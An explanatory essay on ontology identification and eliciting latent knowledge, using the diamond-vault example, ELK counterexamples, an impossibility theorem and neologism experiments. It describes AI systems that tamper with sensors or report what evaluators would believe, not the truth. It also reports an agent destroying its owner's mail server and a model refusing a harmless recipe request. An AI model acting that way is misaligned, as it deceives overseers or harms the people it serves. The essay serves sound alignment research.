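Suppose an AI built to make diamonds can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms. When it sees the results of nuclear experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation available to it is that a huge computer, made of indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear physics and controls what the AI's webcam shows. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer and would place no value on ordinary diamonds.

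A sensible AI would redefine carbon as nuclei with six protons, but according to Arbital, there is no known general formula for doing this. Arbital says the problem will probably arise well before an AI discovers new physics, because an AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent ordinary diamonds first.

Redefinition can also involve a value judgement. Carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and someone has to decide whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where the facts about its brain may be clear but people still have to decide how much to care about it. The AI could ask its programmers, but "programmer" is another category it has to find in the new model.

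### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked a similar question about networks that learn their own models of the world. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model and a human's.

Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault with sensors and machinery. One network, the predictor, takes the start of a camera recording and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted videos look good to people. A video can look good because the plan keeps the diamond safe, or because the plan tampers with the camera so that a theft doesn't show. To predict the video correctly when a plan involves tampering, the predictor must somehow represent that tampering.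 Christiano and colleagues therefore want a way to extract that information from the predictor.

They consider training a second network, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. People supply answers for situations simple enough that they can be sure. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point (x, y, z), the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
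- A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

Their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" would be as follows:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no |
| A thief obviously tampers with the camera and takes it | no | no |
| A thief tampers undetectably and takes it | no | yes |

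People can't label the undetectable theft correctly, so the training data leaves it out, and the two reporters, the simulator and the translator, have the same loss. If people mislabel some of the other examples, training favours the simulator. With 1,000 examples, ten of them mislabelled, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while a perfectly accurate translator matches 990.

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed remedy by looking for any conceivable case in which it fails. In one such remedy, a person would operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then supply the correct labels. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. A reporter could still avoid the penalty by imitating an extremely thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could devise but misses tricks based on physics that nobody understands.

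AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network that predicts well may take far less computation than producing explanations people can follow. People could instead adopt the best predictive model as their own. But that model might have no category for "diamond", which brings back the problem of ontology identification.

Another approach is to penalise complexity, because the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning while the translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the human model stays the same size. If the human model takes a million parameters, a penalty favours a dictionary of 10,000 parameters but disfavours one of ten million. Penalising computing time is more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues leave open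 whether some training set would make this advantage large enough.

Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for solutions, gives a counterexample in which a simulator uses that state as a random number to pick any situation that fits the video.

These counterexamples show that the remedies aren't guaranteed to work, but not that training would usually produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translating would be the most natural way for a reporter to answer.

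### Would capable systems share human categories?

If good learners converge on human categories, the first two premises are much weaker. The evidence for convergence is good for broad categories, such as trains and dogs, but weaker for finer distinctions. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reply that the gap between human and machine categories will probably widen as machines surpass people. They cite a move that surprised experts, move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016.

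Superhuman ability doesn't require different categories. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, yet it relies on the ordinary concept of number. The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero are better evidence of different categories. But grandmasters seem to have learned some of these concepts, so people may be able to acquire a machine's category once someone has found it.

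Language models may also inherit human categories from text. A model that predicts what people write has to learn how they use "diamond" and "stolen". This is a strong objection to the story of the diamond-making AI, whose programmers had to define diamond by hand. It is weaker against the story of the vault, because Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model understands the question and knows that the answer is wrong. Human text may even make a simulator easier to learn, since it contains so much information about what people believe.

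Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI will differ from people mainly in its understanding of basic physics. They worry more about messy differences that don't match any abstraction a person would recognise. Their evidence was that researchers could interpret only some of the computations inside language models, but the rest might use familiar concepts in unfamiliar arrangements.

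Even complete agreement about categories would not guarantee honest reports. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume that an AI and its developers use the same variables, and prove that training can still produce a system that reports what its evaluator would believe. Convergence on human categories could therefore let developers define the diamond without ensuring that the AI reports honestly where it is.

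### Correcting and testing behaviour

Besides stating what they want in words, people can correct a system with labelled examples until its category of "safe" matches theirs. This works for mistakes that people can recognise, but Friedl and colleagues' theorems concern mistakes they can't.

They call an answer y about a hidden variable Y honest if the AI considers no other value more probable:

P_A(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes), for every ŷ.

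The evaluator can't see Y either, so it rewards answers that match its own best guess. In the first theorem, the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the AI can learn, so any AI that earns the maximum reward in every situation must reproduce them. In the second, the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method doesn't favor any particular system among those that do equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

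An engineer might correctly label thousands of simple programs as working or broken. A system trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether a program works or whether the engineer would think it works. These predictions differ only when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

Real training, however, is biased towards some solutions over others, and it may be biased towards honest ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, large models often outperformed the small model that had labelled their training data, so they did not simply copy its mistakes. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, which covers only systems that earn the most reward possible, but it suggests that the theorem is a poor guide to ordinary training. But the improvement was much smaller when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

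Borderline cases are harder to correct with examples. The forum discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* asks where information about human values would come from if a finite set of factual answers could determine the whole mapping. One participant answers that it comes from assuming that the categories have a true boundary. This assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a diamond is in a vault, but much less so when the question is whether a chimpanzee is a person.

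Another response is to judge a system by its behaviour, as engineers often do with complicated machines. Wider testing leaves less room for a mismatch, and testers can hide the diamond themselves so that they know the correct answer. But a system that simulates its evaluator passes every test that the evaluator can grade correctly. How much this matters depends on the use. People can check most of what a recipe assistant does, but the vault's designers wanted an AI because they couldn't follow the plans themselves.

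### Looking inside

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result covers only training methods that depend on behaviour alone. A method that also examined the AI's internal workings might distinguish an honest system from a simulator, and they suggest using interpretability tools to provide feedback. Much of the argument therefore depends on the fifth premise.

Inspection tools are improving, and the teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing contest used some of them. But sparse autoencoders can merge features or miss them, and natural language autoencoders sometimes make false claims. Both also leave people with descriptions in familiar words, which may not match the model's categories. The premise that inspection is unreliable is well supported for now, but better tools could make it false.

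### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that familiar labels encourage researchers to see human concepts in machines. Calling a unit a "sentiment neuron", for example, suggests that it tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment. They propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

To teach a language model a new word w, they add it to the model's vocabulary and represent it by a list of numbers, E_w, called its embedding. They then collect prompts x that contain the word, each with one answer y⁺ that shows the concept and another y⁻ that doesn't. Training adjusts only E_w, to minimise the average of

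L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

which is low when the model favours y⁺ over y⁻. The other parameters stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

One experiment tried to capture a model's own idea of a good answer. The model scored its answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for extremely "good" answers in this new sense, the model scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" answers. The model refused on safety grounds when asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The difference in scores is small, but the word did reveal something about how the model judges answers.

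In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, on Gemma, a small Google model. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The model could often describe what a word meant, although the training examples contained no descriptions. To check the descriptions, the researchers put them in the prompt in place of the words, which closed 83% of the gap.

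More strangely, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained it to associate with single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The evidence of a mismatch is modest, because a person might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out.

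Researchers came closer to a machine's own category when they gave Gemma a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. But the researchers already knew how to measure this property, so they could generate examples of it.

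New words have less of an advantage when ordinary ones are enough. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compares two new words with plain instructions on another small model. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instructions closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instructions did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. Using both new words together reduced the figure for children's answers to 23.4%, although the ability to combine words is one of the main reasons for coining them.

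None of these experiments started from a category that a model used but nobody had noticed. Researchers would need examples of such a category to train a word for it, and to find those examples they would first need some other sign of the category, such as AlphaZero's preference for moves that people would not have chosen.

### Observed and predicted harm

Researchers have measured some of the errors that unintended categories cause. Classifiers have labeled images by texture instead of by object, and image searches have matched pictures by the camera that took them instead of by subject. These failures support the second and fourth premises, but they are losses of accuracy, mostly in experiments designed to expose them.

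AI agents have also done damage, but this does not establish a category mismatch. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent caught between obeying its owner and keeping another person's secret. It could have asked that person to change their password, but it destroyed its own mail server instead. The study attributes this to a lack of common sense, since the agent did not realise that its owner would lose the use of the server too. An agent could have the ordinary concepts of a secret and a server and still reason this badly. To demonstrate a mismatch, researchers would have to find a category in the model that covers different cases from the corresponding human category, and show that changing it changes what the agent does.

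The more serious harms are still predictions. De Blanc's agent operated in a simulated corridor, and the diamond-making AI and the vault are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues study the worst case because they fear that methods which work for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. This is a reason to work on the problem early, but the prediction is hard to test because an honest reporter and a human simulator differ only where people can't tell which answer is right. Researchers can partly get around this by withholding the correct answers from the people or models that supply the labels, then using those answers to grade the result.
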